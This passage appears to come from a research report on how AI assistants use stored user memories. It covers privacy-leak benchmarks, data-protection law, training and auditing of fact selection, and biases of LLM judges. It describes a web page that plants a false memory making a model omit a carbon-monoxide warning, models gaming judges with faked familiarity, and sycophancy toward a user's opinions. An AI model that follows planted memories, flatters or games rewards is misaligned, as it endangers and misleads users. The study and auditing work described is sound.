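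GPT-5 labeled which facts were necessary for each task and which were inappropriate. It did so ten times in each of three roles: a person who guards their privacy closely, a pragmatist, and someone unconcerned about privacy. The researchers kept only the labels that all the responses agreed on. The average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold, which left about 56 unlabeled.

In the table, *completeness* is the average share of necessary facts that the model included. *Violations* is the share of facts that the model disclosed at least once where they didn't belong, across all tasks and five attempts at each.

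| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The violation rates are high partly because a fact counts as leaked even if it leaks only once. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of leaking at least once in 200 independent messages. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The rate reached 25.1% only when the model attempted every task five times, which few users would do, so 9.6% is closer to ordinary use.

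Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that models with fewer violations often omit more of the necessary facts, as GPT-4o did. But violations and completeness correlate at only about 0.35 across the eight models they tested. GPT-5, for example, included nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B with about a third of the violations.

Models often picked the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also disclosed 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. In a message to a benefits coordinator, a model included the court's case number for the user's divorce. The coordinator may need to know about the divorce, but not the case number. Another message, written to negotiate a lease with a landlord, disclosed that the state had suspended the user's nursing license.

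The researchers tested GPT-5 with three sets of privacy instructions. Stricter instructions reduced violations, but GPT-5 also included fewer necessary facts. Qwen-3 30B committed fewer violations when it reasoned before writing, with almost no loss of completeness. Violations rose as the researchers added more inappropriate facts to memory, so the problem may grow the longer someone uses an assistant. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that further training for helpfulness can lead models to share private memories in the wrong setting, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

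The labels are a weak point because GPT-5 assigned them, not the people whose privacy is at stake. The researchers cite earlier findings that language models either agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. If GPT-5 was too cautious, the violation rates are too high. On the other hand, the LLM judge counted a fact as disclosed only if the message stated it completely and explicitly, so it missed hints. Hannoon and colleagues did not use the benchmark for their main experiments, partly because many of its memories make sense only when read together and much of the released data has no labels.

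### Which preferences models carry into formal letters

A preference can also be out of place in a message to someone else. To test this, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the CIMemories profiles and tasks in *BenchPreS* and gave each of ten users five preferences about how the assistant writes: a role to adopt, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname. For example, a user may like jokes and bold text in everyday chats, but only the bold text suits a letter to a tax agent.

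The benchmark pairs these preferences with 39 formal tasks, for a total of 1,950 cases. The assistant should suppress the preference in about two-thirds of them. Three of the researchers labeled the cases independently and dropped the 5.7% of candidates they disagreed on, so the benchmark excludes most borderline cases.

The table shows how often four of the ten models applied preferences that didn't suit the task and preferences that did. The last two columns show the results when the models were also told to use only the preferences that suit the task.

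| Model | Unsuitable applied | Suitable applied | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

One model addressed a loan officer as "Financial Wizard", and another signed a message to an insurance agent "Rambo". Jokes and nicknames can also make a message less effective. On a five-point scale of how well the message achieved its purpose, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.9 without preferences in memory to 3.7 with them, while GPT-5.2's score stayed the same.

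The four models in the table applied suitable preferences about equally often, but GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable ones less than half as often as Gemini 3 Pro, so it was more selective. These results only partly support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that models apply all preferences more or less strongly instead of selecting them by context.

The added instruction helped much more than the privacy instructions in CIMemories did. A likely reason is that keeping jokes out of a loan application takes only a sense of formality, while writing to a landlord requires judging each fact separately. The high rates without the instruction may also come partly from the standard prompt. Both benchmarks use a copy of ChatGPT's memory template, which includes an instruction to consider memories when writing a response.

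### What data-protection law requires

The GDPR's principle of *data minimisation* requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing, so the law treats relevance and necessity as separate conditions. Ruth's divorce is relevant to her request for more time to pay, but she can make that request in the letter without mentioning the divorce.

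Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, a company must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR also prohibits processing *special categories* of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories cover health, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

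Ruth's peanut allergy and religion fall into these categories, and her view on rents probably does too. Her divorce doesn't, although it may be the fact she most wants to keep from her landlord. A filter that blocked only special categories would allow the divorce and remove the allergy from her dinner request.

The GDPR's definition of processing includes using data as well as storing it, so these principles apply to individual answers, though it is less clear how. If the purpose is to personalize answers in general, a company could argue that it needs almost everything Ruth has mentioned. If the purpose is to answer the current request, loading all eight of her facts for a question about ibuprofen is hard to justify when only three matter. The company could reply that a system can't find the relevant facts without processing the others first.

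Consent raises a similar problem. Ruth may have agreed to let the assistant store her allergy because she wanted safe recipes, and that agreement may not cover using it in a message to her employer. The assistant has also stored her nephew's shellfish allergy, which is health data he may never have agreed to share.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless users ask it to. It stated this aim in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which introduced the memory feature in February 2024. But on its current help page, OpenAI also warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. According to its privacy notice for ChatGPT's health feature, health conversations can create memories that personalize later chats if memory is on. These statements are compatible if ChatGPT saves such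 details only when users ask. In the donated ChatGPT data, however, health information was common, and users had requested few of the memory entries.

ChatGPT users may also see an option called "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a fact without deleting its source. As OpenAI describes it, the option applies to the fact in general, not to messages for particular recipients. If Ruth wanted her lawyer but not her landlord to hear about the divorce, she would have to tell ChatGPT that herself.

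OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives more general guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it revised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Understanding Ruth's intentions would help an assistant guess whether she wants the landlord to know, but the assistant still has to decide what to do when it can't tell.

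An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), classed web requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects, which a model should minimize. In one example, a user asks about a tax credit, and a website offers an instant check through a link containing the user's income and Social Security number. The model should look for a more legitimate source instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the October 2026 version similar in practice to the old one. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

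By default, Anthropic doesn't save facts about sensitive topics such as health or religion. This prevents some unwanted disclosures, but a rule based on topics can't let a fact be shared with a lawyer and withheld from a landlord.

### When leaving a fact out does harm

An assistant that never used sensitive facts would sometimes put users in danger. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveler whose nurse had suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the traveler had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, but a ban on using health facts could have left the traveler without that recommendation.

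OpenAI makes an exception for serious risks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, so the gain in everyday use is unknown.

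Turning off memory doesn't disable such safety uses. A critic could object that some people turn it off because they want to discuss their distress without leaving a record. The exception is easier to defend if it is limited to cases where a life may be at risk.

### Using a fact silently, mentioning it or asking

Using a fact silently works well when the answer is safe and useful without an explanation. If Ruth plans to send the Thai menu to her guests, the assistant can leave out peanuts without mentioning her allergy. But she can't correct a mistake she doesn't see. If the assistant had confused her with a friend who has the allergy, she might never learn why it stopped suggesting satay.

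Mentioning the fact lets the user check it. For the ibuprofen question, the assistant should tell Ruth that its advice depends on her age, partly so she doesn't pass the same dose on to someone else. But anyone who sees the answer will also see the fact, and Axios notes that a chatbot bringing up past conversations can be unsettling.

Asking is best when the user's wishes are uncertain and a mistake is hard to undo. In the late rent example, Ruth can't take back a mention of the divorce once the landlord has read it. There is a 70% chance that she doesn't mind mentioning it, in which case including it is worth 5. Asking her is therefore worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average, compared with 0 for leaving the divorce out. The burden of asking can be small, since the assistant can draft the letter without the divorce and ask Ruth separately whether she wants to add a sentence about it.

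Yoon and colleagues point out that asking doesn't suit agents meant to act without the user. Such an agent should generally withhold a private fact unless the task requires it or leaving it out would be dangerous, and then disclose as little as possible. If it books a restaurant for Ruth and her coworkers, it should request a peanut-free meal for one guest without naming her. The kitchen staff need to know about the allergy, but they may not need to know who has it until the food is served.

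## Learning from people which facts matter

An assistant can't ask its user about every fact in memory, so developers try to train models to select the relevant ones. Training requires labeled examples, such as "Ruth's age is relevant to her ibuprofen question". The labels can come from the user, from an outside annotator who judges on the user's behalf, or from another language model. These sources often disagree, and a model trained on labels from one source will also learn that source's mistakes.

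### The user, an annotator or a model

Search researchers have compared users' judgments with those of outside annotators. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had made for their own reasons. Assessors then chose between two sets of ten results, sometimes for their own query and sometimes for someone else's. In five experiments, the researchers had deliberately made one set worse, for example by leaving a word out of the search.

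People preferred the better set of search results more consistently when the query was their own, although two of the five differences could be due to chance. In the missing-word experiment, it took 24 people judging their own queries to establish which set was better, and 43 people judging someone else's. The search results weren't personalized, and Chouldechova and Mease predicted that personalization would widen the gap, perhaps enough to make other people's judgments useless for many experiments.

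Expertise matters too. They describe an earlier study of programming and biomedical queries in which assessors without expertise focused too much on the query's keywords. Such an assessor might connect Ruth's ibuprofen question with her nursing career and overlook her age.

A language model can produce many more labels than people can, but someone has to check it against users' judgments first. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Bing collected a small set of careful judgments from real searchers, chose the model and prompt that matched them best, and used these to label results in bulk. The model matched searchers' judgments better than any group of human labelers in the study. But in a test on an older collection of documents, telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered its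 agreement with the original assessors, measured by kappa, from 0.38 to 0.32.

Thomas and colleagues also point out that more labels don't help if the labelers systematically misunderstand what searchers want. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether models should ever fully replace people as the source of correct labels.

### Facts extracted from real conversations

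Zhang and colleagues compared people with models at all three stages of personalization. In the extraction stage, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B listed facts about 47 real people from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 30 invented users from three synthetic datasets. Three annotators judged whether each of the 1,983 facts made sense given the conversation. They found problems with 22% more of the facts from real conversations than from synthetic ones.

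Annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 facts. GPT-5.4 inferred the likely reasons, so the percentages below are approximate. About 54% were overgeneralizations, such as inferring from one translation request that a user is learning French. Another 20% lacked evidence in the conversation, and 16% confused the content of a task with the user's life. For example, a user who requested a fictional cover letter was described as having five years of marketing experience.

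The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to detect these errors from the annotators' labels. It caught 93% of the problematic facts, and 59% of the facts it flagged were problematic. They penalized missed errors more than false alarms in training, because the model that extracts the facts can revise a flagged fact instead of deleting it. In a trial with 250 facts, revising the flagged ones raised the average acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

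### How many facts people and models select

For the selection stage, Zhang and colleagues paired 41 requests with the real users' facts, which gave 3,969 pairs. Each of three annotators marked about 20% of the pairs as relevant, while the five models marked 40% to 60%.

This difference explains much of the low agreement between people and models. Their average kappa was 0.30, compared with 0.43 among people. If a person marks 20% of pairs and a model marks 50%, their kappa can't exceed 0.40, even if the model marks every pair the person did.

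The instructions may have contributed. The question was whether the assistant should take a fact into consideration, but the instructions defined a yes as a fact that "would change the response in ANY way", including its tone or examples. Some facts would change an answer but shouldn't. The models may have correctly judged whether a fact would change the response, while the people judged whether it should. But the researchers found that refining the prompt helped only slightly, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation.

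The human labels have other limitations. According to a caption in the paper, the annotators' screen showed how the models had voted. The researchers chose the three annotators from a pilot group of seven, partly because their judgments agreed reasonably well. Both choices may have raised the agreement figures. The annotators were also judging facts about strangers, and none of the 47 users said which facts they would want an assistant to use.

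### Training on the majority vote

Zhang and colleagues used the annotators' majority vote to train two models to select facts. One was another copy of RoBERTa, which reads a request and a fact and classifies the fact as relevant or irrelevant. The other was Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They trained it with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It works as follows:

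1. The model receives one request and one fact, and writes five separate answers. Each contains some reasoning and a yes or no.
2. Each answer earns a reward that depends on the annotators' majority vote.
3. The training program compares each answer's reward with those of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

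The comparison in the third step, which PURPLE also uses, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for answer i and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't, and two of the five match. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the matching answers get +1.22 and the others get −0.82. If all five give the same verdict, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that pair.

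Some other methods train a second model to estimate what reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that this model is typically as large as the first, and that GRPO avoids needing it by using the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which is that when nearly all the rewards are the same, the few exceptions count for more. For example, if only one of the five answers matches the vote, it gets +2.

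The fourth step increases the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D.

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits the benefit of a single adjustment. If ε is 0.2, an answer with an A of 1.22 that becomes 50% more likely contributes 1.2 × 1.22 = 1.46 instead of 1.83, so raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for that distance.

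The table compares the trained models with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest F1 score of the five untrained models in the earlier comparison.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, after GRPO | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

In one example, a user asks how a mode differs from a scale in music, and the fact to be judged is that the user is creative. Before training, Qwen3-4B marked the fact as relevant because a creative person might like more examples. After training, it marked the fact as irrelevant because the definition is the same for everyone.

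RoBERTa's test set covered only five requests, so the small difference between the two trained models could be due to chance. Because the same three annotators labeled both the training and test data, the models may have learned those annotators' habits and could do worse on labels from other people.

### What lower recall means for an allergy

Training raised Qwen3-4B's precision but lowered its recall. For every 100 relevant facts, the untrained model found 94 and also selected about 259 irrelevant ones. The trained model found 67 and selected about 43 irrelevant ones. Training therefore removed about 216 irrelevant facts but lost 27 relevant ones. This is an improvement only if missing a relevant fact does less than eight times as much harm as including an irrelevant one.

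Ruth's preference for bullet points probably meets that condition, but her peanut allergy doesn't. Missing the allergy could put her in the hospital, while including an irrelevant fact usually just adds an unnecessary sentence. Zhang and colleagues don't report which kinds of facts the trained model missed. If it mostly missed style preferences, the omissions did little harm. But the majority vote records only whether a fact is relevant, not how much it matters, so nothing in the training taught the model to prioritize allergies over bullet points.

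Increasing the reward for allergies wouldn't help. Multiplying every reward for a pair by 100 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 100, so A_i stays the same. A developer could instead multiply A_i by a weight for serious cases, or include more such cases in the training data.

A simpler precaution is to pass allergies and medicines to the answering model every time, bypassing the selector. This would add a few irrelevant facts to most prompts. It would also miss facts that matter for safety only in combination, such as the nephew's visit, which matters because of his shellfish allergy.

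The labels can also be wrong about safety. If one annotator knows that age affects the risks of ibuprofen and the other two don't, the majority vote marks Ruth's age as irrelevant, and training then teaches the model to ignore her age. For medical requests, one pharmacist's label may be more useful than the votes of several people without medical training.

### Labels from the answer itself

Some developers avoid these judgments by labeling a memory as relevant if a test question can't be answered without it. *Recall Begets Recall* (2026) trains a model on such memories and on ones that a similarity search ranks highly but that don't help answer the question. The model is also given the memories it has already selected, so it could learn that the nephew's allergy matters once it has selected his visit. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) similarly rewards a model when the memory it has built is necessary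 and helpful for answering the final question.

These labels don't depend on an annotator's taste, but they require questions with known answers. They can also be too narrow, because a fact can improve an answer without being necessary for it. For example, an assistant can tell Ruth the standard adult dose without knowing her age, but knowing it could improve the answer.

### Whether people prefer the personalized answer

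Selecting the right facts doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the third stage of their study, Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the facts that a majority of annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators then compared each personalized answer with a generic one and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better.

One reason may be that a model doesn't always use its judgment of relevance when it writes. *PairPref* reports that models often picked the appropriate reply for each of two situations, but applied the user's preference in both when they wrote the replies themselves.

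Zhang and colleagues' annotators again judged on behalf of strangers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged answers to their own questions. Participants had ChatGPT produce a profile and a list of recent questions from their history, removed anything they didn't want to share, and added events from the past month. For each question, a similarity search fetched nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without, and the participant chose between them without knowing which was which.

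After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people. The table shows the results under three sets of instructions for using memory.

| Participant's choice | Conservative | Ordinary | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with memory | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Answer without memory | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

The gap under ordinary instructions is small enough to be due to chance. It also combines results that differ widely between models. With those instructions, people more often preferred the answer with memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.5% preferred the answer without memory and 30.7% preferred the one with it.

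Two examples show how memory can help or hurt. One user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Memory included plans to watch a trilogy of Spider-Man films, so the model could suggest one film a night, and the user slightly preferred that answer. Another user asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. Memory showed that this user is most productive around noon, so the model suggested starting then. The user strongly preferred the generic answer, which had a more detailed plan, even though the remembered fact seems relevant. Neither user gave a reason.

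These percentages don't describe everyday use. The researchers started with 100 questions per participant and kept the 15 for which an LLM judge found the largest differences due to memory. People would probably have said "about the same" more often if the study had kept questions for which memory made little difference.

### Predicting what users prefer

The researchers used these judgments to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer. A standard reward model gives each answer a score R, based on the request q, and predicts that people will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

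P = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. The new model also considers the user's memories. It predicts the probability that the user will prefer the answer written with memory as

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂).

Each x is a feature of the comparison, such as how much longer the answer with memory is. Each w is a weight that the model learns from people's choices, and b is a constant. To find the features, the researchers had a language model read batches of labeled comparisons and propose criteria that might explain people's choices. It then merged duplicates, which left 12 features in one run, three of them about memory.

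The two largest weights were for having more headings (0.65) and for being longer (0.57). The relevance of the memories to the question (0.39) and whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user (0.32) had smaller weights, and making unwarranted assumptions had a negative one (−0.20). All weights are per standard deviation. If b is zero, p is 77% when the answer with memory is one standard deviation higher on headings and length alone, and 71% when it is instead one standard deviation better on all three memory features. A developer who trained an assistant with this reward might therefore get longer answers with more headings before getting answers that use memory better.

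The model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly for people it hadn't seen in training. The best LLM judge, which received a written list of criteria for good memory use, scored 59.6%, and always choosing the answer without memory would have scored 55.0%. With only the nine features that weren't about memory, the model scored 67.0%, so the memory features added 5.8 points.

A simple rule explains part of the model's success. The researchers report how often people preferred each version for each of the three AI models that wrote the answers. Always choosing the more popular version for each AI model would have been right about 64% of the time. That rule relies on hindsight, but its 64% is a harder baseline to beat than 55.0%.

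The test used only the 291 comparisons where people had called one answer "much better". Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, and chose the same side for 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The researchers describe their model as approaching people's own consistency, but a model could score higher than 73.9%. If each judgment had a 15% chance of differing from the person's settled preference, two judgments would agree about three-quarters of the time, while a model that knew the settled preference would match 85% of judgments. The 73.9% figure is also rough, because it comes from only 46 comparisons.

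### Why LLM judges reward visible personalization

In the same 291 comparisons, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time. A standard reward model chose it 81% of the time when the memories were in its prompt, but only 20% when they weren't. Personal details in the prompt seem to make an answer that repeats them look better.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, isolated this effect by telling Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, while giving it no information about anyone. An LLM judge's average score for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 on a ten-point scale, while its score for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. When the judge had a profile to compare the answer with, the false familiarity raised the score much less, from 4.87 to 5.48 with one kind of profile and from 0.81 to 1.78 with another.

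Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common. If such a judge supplied the reward, an assistant could improve its score by opening with "As a nurse, you'll know…" without changing the advice. It would also learn to select more facts, because each one is another chance to look personal. The effect depends on the judge, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a user fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale, while people's ratings hardly differed. An assistant trained on Claude's ratings might learn to use a fact without mentioning it, even when the user needs to check it.

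Spohn and colleagues address this by having the judge score narrow qualities, such as persuasiveness, and inventing users who are equally likely to want more or less of each one. A persuasiveness score of 8 out of 10 counts as 8 for a user who wants more and 3 for one who wants less, so an assistant that ignores the user averages 5.5 however biased the judge is. The method suits style, but it can't establish whether an allergy should change a recipe, because an allergy isn't an arbitrary preference.

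Other studies found that LLM judges agree closely with people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge matched the majority of human annotators in 90% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.80. Feng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 between their judge and two annotators, weighted to give partial credit for near misses. But the annotators in both studies were not the users themselves. The first group chose the answer that was "more personalized and useful", and the second followed the same grading guidelines as the judge. High agreement with them shows that a model can apply the same standard as annotators, but not that users share that standard.

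Outsiders may also find it hard to judge answers on a user's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people judging answers to personalized prompts agreed with one another on individual qualities 58% of the time, while models agreed with one another 92% of the time. The sample was small, and the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested whether LLM judges could predict real users' satisfaction with a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scientist's interests. The 21 users, all computer science researchers, were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints included nine common problems that the team's automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that applied a claim about one paper to all of a person's work. The team then gave four LLM judges a definition of each problem,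 some examples and the same material the users had seen. None predicted users' satisfaction significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Of the 31 personalization papers that Balepur and colleagues surveyed from a major 2025 conference, only two included studies with real end users.

### What users' preferences leave out

Users are better than strangers or models at judging what they like, but an answer they like isn't always a good one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told participants to judge answers only by which one they would prefer to receive. This instruction has the same weakness as Cooper's measure, because Ruth might choose an answer about rent control that agreed with her, and her choice would then label her opinion as relevant. Human feedback can already reward agreement, and memory gives the model more of the user's opinions to agree with.

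None of the 12 features in the reward model measures whether an answer is true. One rewards committing to a recommendation, so a confident wrong answer could score higher than a careful correct one. Users also can't penalize an omission they don't notice. Ruth might prefer a short answer about ibuprofen that leaves out the warning about her age, because she doesn't know she needs that warning.

The researchers add that a predicted preference isn't consent. A model might correctly predict that Ruth would like a more moving letter to her landlord, but that wouldn't give it permission to mention her divorce.

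A developer could therefore ask different people about different parts of an answer. Ruth is the best judge of whether she wants bullet points and whether the landlord may hear about her divorce, but a pharmacist is a better judge of whether her age changes the dose. The label for rent control should come from someone who knows the evidence and hasn't seen her opinion.

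## Auditing which facts changed an answer

Someone has to check which facts change an assistant's answers, however a developer trains it to select them. Reading the answers isn't enough. In one scenario from *Remembered as Brief*, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began a 333-word answer with a warning never to run it indoors or in an attached garage. After the model summarized a web page that planted a false memory that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, its whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." A reader couldn't tell from that answer that the model had left out a warning about carbon monoxide because of a memory.

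Preferences that users actually state can have the same effect. In all five models tested, the memory "prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out a critical item. For Gemini, the share rose from 16% to 64%. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. An auditor can find the cause with a *counterfactual test*, by asking the same question with one user fact changed or removed and comparing the answers.

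### Separating an effect from chance

Models often write a different answer each time they receive the same prompt, so comparing one answer from each condition proves little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a procedure that takes this variation into account. Applied to a user fact, it has four steps:

1. The auditor changes or removes one fact and keeps the request and all other facts the same.
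2. The model writes several answers in each condition.
3. The auditor calculates T, a measure of how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. A program shuffles all the answers into two random groups and calculates T again. It repeats this B times.

The result is

p = (1 + n) / (1 + B),

where n is the number of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If the fact has no effect, it doesn't matter which condition an answer came from, so the shuffles show how large a difference ordinary variation can produce. A small p is evidence that the fact changed the answers.

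Suppose an auditor asks an AI whether rent control makes housing cheaper, once with Ruth's opinion in memory and once without. The AI says yes with her opinion and no without it, which looks like sycophancy. The auditor then samples ten answers in each condition and gets six yes answers with her opinion and three without it, a gap of 30 percentage points. But when the auditor randomly shuffles the answers between the two conditions 999 times, about 369 shuffles produce a gap at least that large. Counting the original result as well, p is 370/1,000, or 0.37. Even seven yes answers against two would give a p of 0.07, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

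A large p doesn't prove that the fact has no effect, because ten answers may be too few to detect one. The auditor therefore samples 200 new answers in each condition and gets 88 yes answers with the opinion and 86 without it. The gap is now one point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11, so the earlier 30-point gap was sampling noise. A small effect could still exist, but narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 4,700 answers in each condition, which is one reason auditors often pool results from many requests.

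For answers that aren't simply yes or no, Rauba and colleagues compare embeddings. A simplified version of their measure is

T = W − C,

where W is the average cosine similarity between answers from the same condition and C is the average between answers from different conditions. If W is 0.86 and C is 0.85, T is 0.01, and shuffling shows whether that is more than chance. This method can miss small but important changes. Two answers that recommend 400 and 1,200 milligrams of ibuprofen in otherwise identical words may have almost the same embedding, so an auditor should compare the doses directly.

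An auditor who tests many facts will also get false alarms. Ruth's table has 18 cells where a fact should have no effect. If none does and the tests are independent, a cutoff of 0.05 gives a 60% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Stricter cutoffs reduce this risk but require more answers.

The measured effect of a user fact also depends on the comparison used. In *Remembered as Brief*, models wrote memory notes after a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers. With these notes, four of the five models left out critical items more often than they did with neutral memory. But when compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase. For the others, having notes from any earlier chat may explain much of the change.

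### Why an audit needs two sets of requests

An audit that checks only for unwanted changes rewards an assistant for ignoring its user. Audits therefore need both an *invariance set* of cases where the fact should change nothing and a *sensitivity set* of cases where it must change the answer. If Ruth asks about the effects of rent control, her opinion on rents belongs in the first set, because the answer should reach the same conclusion with or without it. If she asks for a Thai menu, her peanut allergy belongs in the second. PersistBench includes helpful memories to avoid rewarding assistants that ignore what they know about the user.

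The table shows invented results for three assistants on 100 invariance requests and 100 sensitivity requests. An assistant passes an invariance request if the test finds no change in the answer, and a sensitivity request if it finds a change in the right direction.

| Assistant | Invariance passed | Sensitivity passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every fact | 95 | 3 | 49 |
| Uses every fact | 10 | 96 | 53 |
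| Selects facts well | 90 | 86 | 88 |

The assistant that ignores every fact would look best if the audit included only the invariance set. It fails five of those requests because a cutoff of 0.05 produces about five false alarms in 100. On the sensitivity set, about half of such false alarms go in the right direction by chance. The direction matters because a change can be useless. For example, if Ruth's age adds a joke about getting old to the ibuprofen answer but no warning, the answer is still wrong.

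In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a study from Meta, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labeled a pair *invariant* if both prompts should get the same response, *dependent* if a correct response needs the demographic information, and *agnostic* if the responses may be the same or different. They acknowledge that these labels depend on value judgments that people could dispute.

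Another option is to judge each change after it happens. In *ConMem* (2026), a language model compares an answer written with a memory to one written without it. It classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, risky or neutral, where neutral means the memory didn't materially change the answer. This avoids labeling every request in advance, but the results depend on the model's judgment, and LLM judges often disagree with users.

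### OpenAI's test of users' names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used counterfactual tests to check whether OpenAI's models treat users differently because of their names. They drew on about 1.1 million requests from ChatGPT Plus users, covering 66 common tasks, and had models answer the same request for users with different names. The names were typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. A name was the most common single entry in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of users' chats.

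GPT-4o then compared the answers. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education to a woman and engineering to a man would fit a harmful stereotype, but a single pair like this can arise by chance. The researchers therefore calculated a net rate,

H = average of (F − R) over all requests,

where F is the share of answer pairs that fit the stereotype and R is the share that fit it in reverse. If women and men each get education projects half the time, F and R are both 25% and H is 0. If women get them 60% of the time and men 40%, F is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, R is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and H is 20%.

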